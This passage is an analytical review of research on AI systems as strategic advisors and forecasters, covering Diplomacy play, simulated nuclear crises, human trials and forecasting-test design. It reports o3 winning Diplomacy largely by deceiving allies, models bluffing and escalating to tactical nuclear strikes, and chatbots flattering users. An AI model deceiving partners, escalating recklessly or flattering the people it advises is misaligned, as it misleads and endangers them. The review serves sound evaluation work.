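In 2022, Meta's system Cicero played the full game of Diplomacy well against people. A language model wrote its messages, while a separate planning program predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. The games were fast and the opponents varied in skill, so the results didn't show that Cicero could beat the best players in the world.

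Cicero's success seems to have come more from its moves than from its messages to other players. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen further games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed them but was still weak at deception and persuasion. A government that wanted help with a negotiation would overestimate Cicero if it looked only at the win rate.

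Cicero was trained specifically for Diplomacy, but general models can now play without such training. Duffy and colleagues built software that lets any language model play the full game, and found that larger models did best while smaller ones played adequately (*Democratizing Diplomacy*, 2025). In games Duffy described for the publication *Every* in June 2025, OpenAI's o3 did especially well, largely by deceiving its allies.

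The models in those games played only against one another, so the results don't show how they would do against people. A model that wins by lying to other models may simply have gullible opponents, and the ranking could change completely if a human played. The laboratory games had the same problem, because the best number to pick depended on how far the other players would reason.

The board game Diplomacy has a winner and a fixed map, and all players have the same information about the armies and know each other's aims. No foreign ministry can count on these conditions.

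### Simulated international crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what the other side would do, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal and action could differ, so models could bluff. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

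At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to give way. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. At most, models reduced the level of violence. They also reasoned in some detail about what their opponents believed, and sent signals they didn't intend to honor.

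The study had no human players, so the 95% isn't evidence that models are more warlike than people would be under the same rules. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), compared language models with 214 national security experts who played a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed, but they differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues, had also found escalation in all five older models it tested, in a simulation where the same model played every country.

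These results are good reason not to let a language model control weapons. They measure strategic judgment less clearly, because a simulated crisis has no agreed right answer. Suppose a nuclear war would be 100 times as bad for a country as giving up a province. If standing firm either keeps the province or leads to war, it is the better choice only when the chance of war is below 1%. Nobody knows that chance for a real crisis. In a simulation it depends on the designer's rules or on how the model on the other side tends to play, so whether a choice is wise or disastrous can depend on the simulation.

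How much weight to give each possible loss is just as open to dispute. Two ministers who agree on every probability may still disagree about how many lives a province is worth. A model playing a game in which nobody dies may also be right, by the rules of that game, to take risks that would be reckless in reality. Human players have the same problem to a lesser degree, because they know the crisis isn't real.

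Historical crises don't settle whether a model has good strategic judgment either. If a simulation copies the Cuban missile crisis, a model that recommends the naval blockade may only be remembering it. The blockade was followed by peace, but that doesn't show it was the best option, because nobody saw what an air strike or a quiet deal at the start would have led to.

Escalation rates are more useful for testing whether a model's advice is stable. If adding a deadline or changing a country's name shifts the model's recommendation from restraint to a nuclear strike, officials can see that its advice is unstable without agreeing on the right answer.

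### Whether AI ability is general

A government can check an AI advisor only on some kinds of question, so it matters whether models that do well on one kind also do well on others. On standard tests, they do. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed a public leaderboard from July 2026 that covered academic knowledge, coding, long documents and paid professional work. Across the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve tests, every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.79. By comparison, the three kinds of good judgment that Mellers and colleagues measured in people had an average correlation of only 0.20.

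Much of the difference comes from which models were in the sample. A leaderboard includes old and new models, and newer models are better in nearly every respect. In the same way, height and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged 5 to 15, although taller adults don't know more words. When Zhu extracted three underlying factors from the scores, the leading one accounted for 74.5% of the variation the tests shared. Adjusting for release date reduced this to about 60%, which is still a large share.

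Using three factors instead of one to predict a model's scores on the professional tests explained only about another 4% of the variation, and with some prediction methods it didn't help.

The Epoch Capabilities Index makes the single-factor idea explicit. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model one capability number C and each test a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

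σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 2 and the model is half a unit better than that, it should score about 73%. The researchers fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains.

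Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully sum up a model, but theirs explained about 81% of the variation in scores on tests with more than 40 results. Claude models did better than predicted at coding and worse on an image-based test, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. This pattern seems to reflect specialization by the companies that trained them.

None of the tests in these two studies was designed to measure strategic judgment, so they don't show whether the general factor extends to it. In the Kickstarter tournament, accuracy correlated at about 0.57 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, but at only 0.30 with a coding test and 0.20 with a broad test of knowledge. These correlations are rough because the tournament included only 19 models, many of them closely related. The Claude models ranked near the bottom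 despite high scores elsewhere, and Google's smallest Gemma model beat one several times its size. In the battery simulation, models with higher science scores managed better up to a point, beyond which higher scores went with worse management.

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts about a simulated world. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, models' accuracy on these forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.43 with their accuracy on ForecastBench's dataset questions and 0.48 with their scores on the Epoch index. A general ability seems to help with strategic tasks, but much less reliably than with exams.

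### Where more capable models forecast worse

Greater capability sometimes hurts forecasting accuracy. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked up to 30 models for a range of values, from their 10th percentile estimate to their 90th. The scoring rule penalized forecasts by how far they were from the outcome. The table shows how accuracy correlated with the Epoch index. A negative number means that more capable models did worse.

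| What the models forecast | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Simulated world, 30 turns ahead | 0.67 |
| Simulated world, 210 turns ahead | −0.42 |
| Artificial epidemic that grows exponentially, then falls | −0.62 |
| Artificial series that grows in a straight line, then falls | 0.61 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962, 2 weeks ahead | 0.64 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
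| House prices after 2005, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |

Stronger models can make larger forecasting errors when growth accelerates and then breaks from its trend. Suppose cases have doubled every week to reach 100, so that eight more doublings would bring them to 25,600. A strong model that extrapolates the pattern puts its upper estimate near that figure, while a weak one estimates 1,000. If the epidemic peaks and falls back to 300, the strong model's error is much larger. Following the trend does little harm when growth is linear.

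Yes-or-no questions don't show how large an outbreak a model forecasts. If the question is whether cases will exceed 500, a model that forecasts 1,000 gives the same answer as one that forecasts 25,600. More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the simulated world, with a correlation of 0.45. Most of the evidence that AI matches superforecasters comes from questions of this kind, so a health ministry that relied on this evidence could pick the wrong model for planning hospital beds.

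The result is less alarming than it looks, because most of these tests gave the models unlabeled numbers. When Merrill and colleagues told the models that a series was COVID-19 cases in a particular country, the correlation turned positive, at 0.39. For hyperinflation, the label made no difference. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, wrote that a currency reform might stabilize them but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

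### Whether training carries over

Experiments can establish transfer where correlations between tests can't, and they are easy to run on AI systems. In one such experiment, Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained small open models on forecasting questions generated automatically from news articles, then tested them on later events (*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, 2025). The trained 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial models.

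Its calibration also improved on standard benchmarks that don't involve future events. This counts as transfer, and it fits the evidence that people seem to apply general rules about probability in new areas more readily than knowledge of a particular field. But knowing how confident to be is only one part of good advice, and these benchmarks didn't require models to choose between policies.

Training a model for one purpose can also unintentionally make it worse at another. Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 before and after the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. For epidemics that grew and then collapsed, this training made the forecast error at least ten times larger in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one.

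The calibration result gives some support to Rob Wiblin's hope that skill trained on questions with feedback will carry over to questions without it. The Llama result shows why developers would need to check each new kind of question separately, but they can't do this directly for questions that never get an answer.

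## Experiments and field reports on people advised by AI

An AI system can give good advice without improving the decisions of the people who consult it. To benefit, they have to ask the right question, recognize that the advice is good, and be able to act on it. For example, a minister who asks how sanctions will affect fuel prices may get an excellent answer and still not learn whether sanctions would prevent an invasion. If each of the three steps goes well 80% of the time, independently of the others, good advice will lead to a better decision only about half the time.

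Better forecasts can come with worse results on something the user cares about. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study in which a bakery business used AI to predict the next day's sales. The forecasts became more accurate and the bakery threw less away, but it sold less.

One possible reason is that the bakers followed the forecasts too closely. Suppose a loaf costs $1 to make and sells for $4. An unsold loaf loses $1 and a missed sale loses $3, so it's worth baking another loaf whenever the chance of selling it is above 25%. A baker who makes as many loaves as the median forecast stops when that chance is still 50%. Bakers therefore need advice on how many loaves to bake, even when the forecast is perfect.

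### Two trials from 2023

The first large trials used versions of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people recruited online to forecast six quantities, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). Two groups could consult GPT-4 Turbo, which had no internet access. The researchers told one group's model to reason like a superforecaster and the other's to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to give forecasts.

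People with the superforecasting assistant had errors 24% smaller than the control group's. People with the deliberately biased assistant did about as well, with errors 28% smaller. This is strange, because the biased assistant gave much worse forecasts when the researchers asked it directly. It overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the superforecasting assistant. Without one question about Bitcoin, on which the superforecasting assistant's users did badly, errors were 41% smaller with the superforecasting assistant and 29% smaller with the biased one.

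*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the trial doesn't show why accuracy improved. A likely reason is that many people had no idea how large the numbers should be. Before the researchers trimmed extreme answers, the groups' results on some questions differed by up to a factor of a thousand. An AI estimate that is 50% too high still helps someone who would otherwise guess a hundredth of the true figure. If so, the trial provides little evidence about experts, who already know roughly how many migrants arrive in a month. The trial also had no group without AI.

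The other trial measured financial results. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave a random half of a group of Kenyan business owners an AI adviser based on GPT-4, which they could ask anything about their business over WhatsApp. The control group got an online business guide instead. The researchers report in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, that 640 owners of businesses such as food stalls and car washes took part between May and November 2023.

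On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses had performed in the top half beforehand may have gained about 15%, while those in the bottom half did nearly 10% worse. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. The weaker owners more often acted on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, while the stronger ones picked ideas that suited their business. One car-wash owner, for example, started selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

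Price cuts show why generic advice can be harmful. A shop that buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100 makes 20. If it cuts the price by 10%, it makes only 10 and has to sell twice as many to earn the same profit. A shop that buys the item for 50 would need to sell only 25% more after the same cut. The same advice could ruin the first shop and help the second, so owners need to know their profit margin before following it.

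Random assignment makes this good evidence that the adviser affected strong and weak businesses differently. The evidence that the owners' judgment caused the difference is weaker, because the researchers didn't randomize which advice people followed. Weaker businesses may also have had thinner margins or less cash, so that the same mistake cost them more. An average effect near zero would have hidden the harm to half the users.

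### Managers with newer assistants

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps people judge new ventures. The 348 participants, who all had experience of business strategy, watched two Kickstarter pitches and picked the one they thought would do better. One was for a water-filter bottle that succeeded, and the other was for a charging and storage device that failed. Some participants could consult a GPT-4o chatbot that had access to the contents of the videos, and some had only three minutes to evaluate each pitch.

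Without a time limit, people using the chatbot listed pros and cons from an average of 9.4 categories, such as costs or market size, compared with 4.1 for those working alone. The chatbot users gave less detail in each category, felt more overloaded with information, and felt less ownership of the analysis.

| | Correct pick without AI | Correct pick with AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 62% | 66% |
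| Time limit | 54% | 65% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. Across the two rows combined, 65% of people with AI picked correctly, compared with 58% of those without. The 95% interval for the difference is about −3 to 18 percentage points, so the results are consistent with a substantial benefit or with none. Because everyone judged the same two ventures, even a clear improvement might have meant only that the chatbot happened to point out the water bottle's strengths. The trial gives much stronger evidence that AI changed what people thought about than that it failed to improve their choices.

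In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) tested whether the design of the assistant matters. In December 2024, they asked 976 managers recruited online to each write a plan for a profitable startup that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. The managers then revised their plans alone, with GPT-4o as an ordinary chatbot, or with Aristotle, a system built on the same model. Aristotle sent each message either to an assistant that proposed theories of how the startup would create value or to one that coached the user in refining a theory.

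Two experts rated every plan from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used AI. The table shows how much more each group's scores rose during revision than the scores of people who worked alone.

| Group and assistant | Manager's own estimate of the chance of success | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, ordinary chatbot | +1.7 points | +0.26 |
| Everyone, Aristotle | +3.3 points | −0.03 |
| People with PhDs, ordinary chatbot | +4.7 points | +0.55 |
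| People with PhDs, Aristotle | +8.4 points | +0.16 |
| At least 10 years as a manager, ordinary chatbot | +0.8 points | +0.20 |
| At least 10 years as a manager, Aristotle | +4.0 points | +0.42 |

Aristotle made people more optimistic without making their plans better on average. The effect on optimism was largest among the 113 people with PhDs. Of the PhDs who used Aristotle, 64% asked it only one question, compared with 34% of those who used the ordinary chatbot. The PhDs who used Aristotle also often gave it the whole task. The 184 experienced managers more often asked Aristotle to evaluate or refine their ideas, and their plans improved.

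*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* overstates this trial's findings when it cites them as showing that an assistant's design determines whether people evaluate its advice or simply delegate. The same design went with more delegation in one group and more evaluation in another. It is also unclear whether Aristotle suited experienced managers better than the chatbot did, because the gap between 0.42 and 0.20 is small enough to be due to chance.

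Camuffo and colleagues also write that experienced managers improved "without confidence inflation". Yet Aristotle raised these managers' self-rated confidence in their theory by 0.39 on a scale from 1 to 7, more than in the sample as a whole. The increase may have been justified, since the experts also thought the plans had improved. But nobody built any of the startups, so we can't tell from the trial whether the managers' confidence or the experts' ratings were right.

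### Using AI to confirm a guess

A more recent pilot, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), scored people's forecasts against real outcomes. Students and other adults in Berkeley forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked in teams of three, but each person entered their own forecasts. Some teams had no AI, and the others had one of four models, from the small Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards, Ming sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it.

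| Forecasts by | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket | – | 0.035 |

Lower scores are better, so people who used AI to check a guess did worse than people without AI, and worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Ming suggests that they used the AI to reinforce their reasoning when they should have challenged it.

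On average, AI barely helped the 42 people who had it. Their mean score was about 0.136, compared with 0.147 for people without AI (lower is better). Even the weakest of the four models scored 0.071 alone, so most of these people would have done better by copying the AI exactly. The 24 who mostly adopted its answers still scored worse than the weakest model, which suggests that they asked poor questions or changed good answers.

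The two extreme groups had only nine people each, and people chose their own way of working. Those who reasoned back and forth also scored much higher on questionnaires about curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's point of view, so they might have done well anyway. They could also have got almost the same score by looking up the market's price, and Ming doesn't report checking whether they did.

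A separate group of 30 people used a model that asked questions and refused to give answers. Of these, 30% reasoned back and forth, compared with 21% of the main group. But those who wanted an answer to copy did no better than people without AI, and almost everyone disliked the tool. A minister would probably stop using such an advisor, even if it improved their reasoning.

### Flattery

An AI advisor can also make this problem worse by agreeing too readily. According to Astral Codex Ten, a chatbot asked for its opinion will at worst work out the user's view from earlier conversations and repeat it. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that the PhDs' optimism may have a milder explanation, which is that Aristotle used causal language familiar to the PhDs, and this may have felt like confirmation. None of these trials varied how readily the AI agreed with people, so they can't show how much harm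 excessive agreement does.

Flattery would make an advisor's agreement weaker evidence. Suppose an official thinks a policy has a 60% chance of working and consults an advisor whose analysis is right 80% of the time. If an honest advisor agrees, the chance rises to 86%. If the advisor instead hides half of its disagreements to please the official, it will agree 90% of the time when the official is right and 60% of the time when the official is wrong. Its agreement should then raise the chance only to 69%, but an official who doesn't know about the flattery will still believe it is 86%.

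Flattery makes disagreement rarer but no less informative. With or without flattery, disagreement should lower the official's estimate to 27%. Officials who suspect flattery should therefore discount praise but take criticism as seriously as they would without that suspicion.

They can also test for it by asking the same question in two separate conversations, once as a supporter of the policy and once as an opponent. If the recommendation changes to match the stated view, it isn't worth much. In a contribution summarized in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the sociologist James Evans suggests using AI mainly to bring out disagreements within an organization. A ministry could have it argue for each option in turn, although it might argue as persuasively for a bad option as for a good one.

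### Too little trust and too much

Some officials won't listen to an AI advisor. Alexander doubts that AI forecasters will change policy much, because governments already adopt many policies that no honest expert supports, and he sees no clear reason why one more expert would stop them. But he thinks people may accept a probability like "11%" more readily from a machine than from a person, because they already expect machines to give such numbers. Both are guesses, and he himself dismissed the first AI forecast that threatened a cause he supports.

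People also give up on good advisors too quickly. Camuffo and colleagues cite experiments in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make small errors, even when the human judgment they used instead was worse. This is a particular risk in forecasting, where good forecasts often look wrong. If an advisor correctly gives three unrelated events a 20% chance each, there is a 49% chance that at least one of them will happen. If that event is a coup, a minister who remembers only that the advisor called it "unlikely" may never consult it again. Letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendation slightly makes them much more willing to use it, which may be worth a small loss of accuracy.

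Too much trust is harder to notice. In the trial of Aristotle, people in both AI groups became more inclined to rely on AI than those who worked alone. This included the Aristotle users, whose plans hadn't improved on average. They couldn't tell, because the experiment gave them no results to judge their plans by. A minister choosing whether to impose sanctions has much the same difficulty judging whether AI advice has helped.

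The right amount of trust also varies from question to question. An official might sensibly accept the AI's estimate of next month's oil price but question its advice on a treaty with no precedent. The Kenyan trial suggests that people who are already good at their job are better at judging which advice to trust, so an AI advisor could help capable governments most and leave badly run ones worse off. However, governments are very different from businesses such as car washes, so the trial is weak evidence about them, and bad advice may do less harm to a weak government that would never have carried it out.

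### When rivals ask the same advisor

A company with a better advisor than its competitors have can find good opportunities first, but companies that all have the same advisor will find them at the same time. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* predicts that foresight may eventually become a commodity, and that companies will then compete on what they add to it, such as private data, better questions and the ability to act quickly.

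Suppose a company would earn $10 million by entering a new market alone, but if two companies entered, each would lose $2 million. If both consult the same advisor and it considers only the market, it will tell both to enter, and both will lose money. To give useful advice, it has to predict what the other company will do, which depends partly on what it tells that company. This resembles the number-guessing games, except that the two players may now reason in exactly the same way.

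A shared advisor can also reveal a plan. A government preparing sanctions might ask which measures would hurt most, and the target could ask the same system what a government in that position is likely to do. If both answers are an oil embargo, the target can find new buyers before the sanctions begin. The sanctioning government can reduce this risk by giving the advisor secret information or by sometimes choosing its second-best option.

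Rivals can both benefit from sharing an advisor. For example, two governments in a standoff may both want to avoid a war, and accurate advice could stop each from wrongly believing that the other is about to attack.

Shared advice also leads people to make the same mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* cites evidence that AI advice can make individuals more accurate while making the average of a crowd less accurate. For example, if 100 forecasters make errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2, their average has an error variance of about 0.21. If AI lowers each person's variance to 0.6 but raises the correlation to 0.8, the error variance of the average more than doubles, to about 0.48.

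Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this effect and found no consistent sign of it. In the Kickstarter trial, people with AI even ended up with lists that were less alike. But the trial measured similarity by each list's distance from the average list, and longer lists tend to be further away. We can learn little from either trial about ten ministries that all rely on one system for years.

*Can AI Do Strategy?*, a theoretical study by Neshenko and Ryall, examines what happens when companies let AI systems compete for them. The systems learn from feedback and can settle into stable patterns in which innovation stops until people introduce a new way of thinking about the market. Because the study is theoretical, it can show that this is possible but not how often it would happen.

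### From summarizing to deciding

How much these findings matter depends on what an organization lets AI do. *Can AI Do Strategy?* sets out a four-level ladder of discretion, which the table applies to sanctions.

| Role | What the AI does | Sanctions example |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Gathers and summarizes information | Summarizes reports on the target's oil exports |
| Associate | Suggests options, while people decide | Recommends an asset freeze over an oil embargo |
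| Unit manager | Makes recurring decisions within fixed limits | Blocks payments that meet set criteria |
| Chief executive | Proposes or makes major commitments | Decides whether to impose sanctions |

According to the essay, the first kind of use is already widespread. Errors in a summary are fairly easy to spot and correct, and people still make the decision. Outsiders can therefore learn very little about strategic advice from an announcement that an army, a ministry or an AI lab "uses AI". To learn anything about the value of such advice, they would need to know whether the system recommended a course of action, whether anyone followed it, and how the result compared with what would have happened otherwise.

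The trials above didn't involve ministers, generals or heads of AI labs, so they can't show how AI advice affects decisions made by such people. Officials have staff who check advice, which should catch some mistakes, but they also face political pressures that volunteers in online experiments don't. Alexander expects defense analysts to start citing AI forecasts in their presentations, perhaps to show that their preferred fighter jet is more likely to be needed. If he is right, AI advice could become common in government without changing many decisions, because officials would cite it only when it supported their existing positions.

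MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Anthropic gave AI more than an advisory role by putting Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small vending business in its San Francisco office. The model sold items at a loss and gave products away, and the shop was soon losing money. The model is now old, and newer ones might do much better. The choice of business fits the essay's prediction that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, since a shop's profits are easy to track and its losses are small.

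By this argument, AI needn't reason the way people do, as long as it visibly performs better. In financial trading, the essay's example, competition pushed companies to let algorithms decide once they had a measurable record of beating people. Strategy has lacked such a record because results arrive slowly and have many causes. Felipe Csaszar argues in the same journal issue that AI can do strategy if people make strategy verifiable, for instance with benchmarks and simulations that test decisions before the real results are in.

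The essay may well be right about where AI will spread, but AI won't necessarily be most useful there. A finance ministry could let AI time its bond sales long before a foreign ministry lets it choose between sanctions and a private threat, even if better advice on sanctions would be worth far more.

Measuring performance can also distort it. If a ministry judges its advisor by how often officials accept its recommendations, the developers have a reason to make it agreeable. If the ministry counts only sanctions that ended in a concession, the advisor looks best when it recommends sanctions against countries that were about to concede anyway.

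## Testing whether an AI forecasts better than people

By late 2026, the best AI systems and the best human forecasters had performed about equally well in live contests, but the contests had too few questions to show which was better. A ministry or an AI lab that needs a firmer answer could run its own test, but it would need far more questions than the 99 that both professionals and bots answered in Metaculus's spring contest.

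### Setting up the contest

The organizers first have to decide which people the AI must beat. For a government, the most useful comparison is with a team of proven forecasters who discuss the questions and revise their answers. The team should forecast during the test itself, unlike ForecastBench's superforecasters, whose answers date from 2024. The test also needs a rule about whether the team can use AI, because if half the team consults chatbots, a tie shows only that the AI matches a team that had help from AI.

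Someone who isn't competing should write the questions and the rules for settling them before anyone knows the outcomes. Nobody should drop a question later because it turned out to be easy or embarrassing.

People and the AI then need the same information at the same deadline. On ForecastBench, according to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), people had seven days to answer, while AI teams got the questions 24 hours before forecasts were due, which left developers no time to steer their AIs by hand. Someone who answered on the first day was working from news about six days older than the AI's. Late forecasts are a bigger problem, because an AI with a search tool can look up what happened. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) excludes them for that reason. If the AI can see market prices, the people should see them too. Some questions should come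 without prices, so that copying them isn't mistaken for forecasting skill.

The forecasts should stay sealed until both sides have submitted them, because people who can see the standings stop giving honest probabilities. In *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), the mathematician Niall MacKay recalls leading a football prediction contest with a few games left. To protect the lead, MacKay switched to more cautious forecasts, which nearly matched those of the runner-up, who had been copying bookmakers' odds. Someone in third place has the opposite incentive, to forecast 100% in the hope of catching up.

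Finally, the organizers should subtract one side's Brier score from the other's on each question. A hard question raises both scores, and the subtraction removes most of that effect. Suppose the AI gives an event a 30% chance and the people give it 20%. If the event doesn't happen, the AI's score is worse by 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05. If it does, the AI's score is better by 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15.

ForecastBench's main comparison can't be paired, because the two sides answered different questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) treats comparisons between ForecastBench leaderboard scores as only approximate and prefers paired ones.

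### How many questions it takes

The number of questions depends on the size of the gap and on how much the paired differences vary. If their standard deviation is s and the true gap is g, the test needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / g²

independent questions. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a gap that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does.

| Standard deviation of paired differences | Questions to detect a gap of 0.01 | Questions to detect a gap of 0.02 |
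|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 780 | 200 |
| 0.15 | 1,760 | 440 |
| 0.20 | 3,140 | 780 |

The middle row is a reasonable guess. MacKay shows that the standard deviation due to luck is no larger than the typical gap between the two forecasts, so it is at most 0.15 for forecasters who usually differ by 15 percentage points. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems on about 1,400 questions, and its confidence intervals imply standard deviations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. A person and an AI system may differ more than two AI systems do, so the organizers should run a small pilot first.

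Comparing an AI with people takes far fewer questions if both answer the same ones. A single forecaster's Brier scores have a standard deviation of about 0.2, judging by intervals that the forecasting company FutureSearch publishes. If the two sides answered separate sets of equally hard questions, detecting a gap of 0.01 would take about 6,300 questions each, compared with 1,760 shared ones.

A forecaster who is ten percentage points off on every question scores 0.01 worse, so a gap that small is worth looking for. With a standard deviation of 0.15, a test with 99 questions would reliably detect only gaps of about 0.04 or more. It would also be too small to show that the sides are equal. Even if the scores tied exactly, the 95% interval would extend 0.03 in either direction, compared with 0.007 for 1,760 questions. Anyone claiming parity should say in advance how large a gap would still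 count as a tie.

The same AI can also give different answers to the same question. When Liptay and colleagues ran one agent eight times on 200 difficult questions, its forecasts for 38% of the questions fell on both sides of 50%. Testers can reduce this noise by averaging the scores of several runs. If they average the forecasts instead, they are testing a new and probably better forecaster, which is fair only if the ministry would use the system that way.

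### Questions that share a cause

The 1,760 questions have to be independent, but questions about world affairs often aren't. A ceasefire in one war could settle questions about oil prices, refugees, an election and a defense budget. If questions come in groups of ten and the paired differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the earlier formula for related questions raises the number needed to about 4,900.

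In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic found that accounting for such groups of related questions could triple the standard error on an ordinary AI test. That is the same loss of precision as having one-ninth as many independent questions. A comparison between an AI and people, however, depends on how the differences between their scores are correlated across questions. If both sides thought the ceasefire equally likely, its effect on their scores largely cancels out. It distorts the comparison most when one side expected it and the other didn't.

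Such bets can also win contests. Suppose 100 questions all depend on a toss-up election. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and scores 0.25. A gambler who assumes that one candidate will win scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The gambler's average of 0.5 is twice as bad as the honest forecaster's score, but the gambler has a 50% chance of finishing first.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, recommend testing over several separate periods, with new forecasts in each. Varying only the dates when questions resolve wouldn't help, because forecasts made before an election, for example, could all still depend on its result.

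### The best of many entrants

Luck matters more when there are many competitors. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), the statistician David Aldous simulated contests with 100 questions and 300 entrants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate entrant, and the very best entrants never won. The best entrants gave nearly identical forecasts and so got nearly identical scores, while the weaker entrants' errors varied more, and a few had errors that happened to move their forecasts toward the actual outcomes.

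The effect was weaker when even the best entrants made sizable errors. Aldous also assumed that entrants err independently, which overstates the effect because real forecasters read the same news. But the risk is large enough to matter. FutureSearch counts 588 entries on ForecastBench's leaderboard. If that many equally good systems each answered 440 questions with independent luck, the top one would look about 0.022 better than it was, which is more than the 0.02 gap that 440 questions are meant to detect.

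The remedy is to choose the system on one set of questions and test it on another. Developers create a similar problem when they keep adjusting a system against the same questions. FutureSearch's combined system led the best single agent by 0.011 on the questions used to build it, and Liptay and colleagues, who work there, acknowledge that this may partly reflect overfitting. On a newer set, its lead was only 0.005. The lead may have shrunk because the system was overfitted to the old questions or because single models had caught up.

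### Tests on past events

A live test on events over the next six months takes more than six months, and FutureSearch points out that nobody can re-run last quarter's contest with a different prompt. So developers often ask a system to forecast past events as if they hadn't happened yet. People who remember what happened can't take such a test fairly, so the AI can be compared only with forecasts that people recorded at the time.

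In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* presented a bot that got 87.7% of 177 past events right, against 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. According to Liptay and colleagues, others have since documented leakage in its approach. Accuracy is also a crude measure, because it scores forecasts of 51% and 99% the same.

Search engines are one source of leakage. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues searched Google for information on 393 settled questions, using its date filter to request only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, a page revealed the answer. One article from 2016 had a sidebar about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, the subject of the question.

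A model then answered 93 of the questions whose answers had leaked, using different sets of pages. With pages without leaks, its Brier score was 0.242, hardly better than always saying 50%. With pages that strongly hinted at the answer or gave it away, its score was 0.108. The difference of 0.134 is more than ten times the gap that a good test is designed to detect, though the average effect across all questions would be smaller.

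The model may also have learned the outcome in training. A common check for this leakage is whether the model does better on events before the published cutoff date of its training data. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check doesn't work. They ran a version of it on five leading models, using only questions settled after the models' cutoffs, and the results still suggested leakage in four of them. Models know more about the months just before their cutoff, so even without leakage they are better at forecasting events soon after it than later ones.

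Zhang and Stadie also planted leaks. They trained two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy's documents included the outcomes of forecasting questions. Seeing an outcome in a single document improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and seeing it in 16 improved it by about 0.04. A vague memory that moves a forecast only halfway to the truth, say from 40% to 70% for an event that happened, still cuts the squared error by three-quarters, from 0.36 to 0.09.

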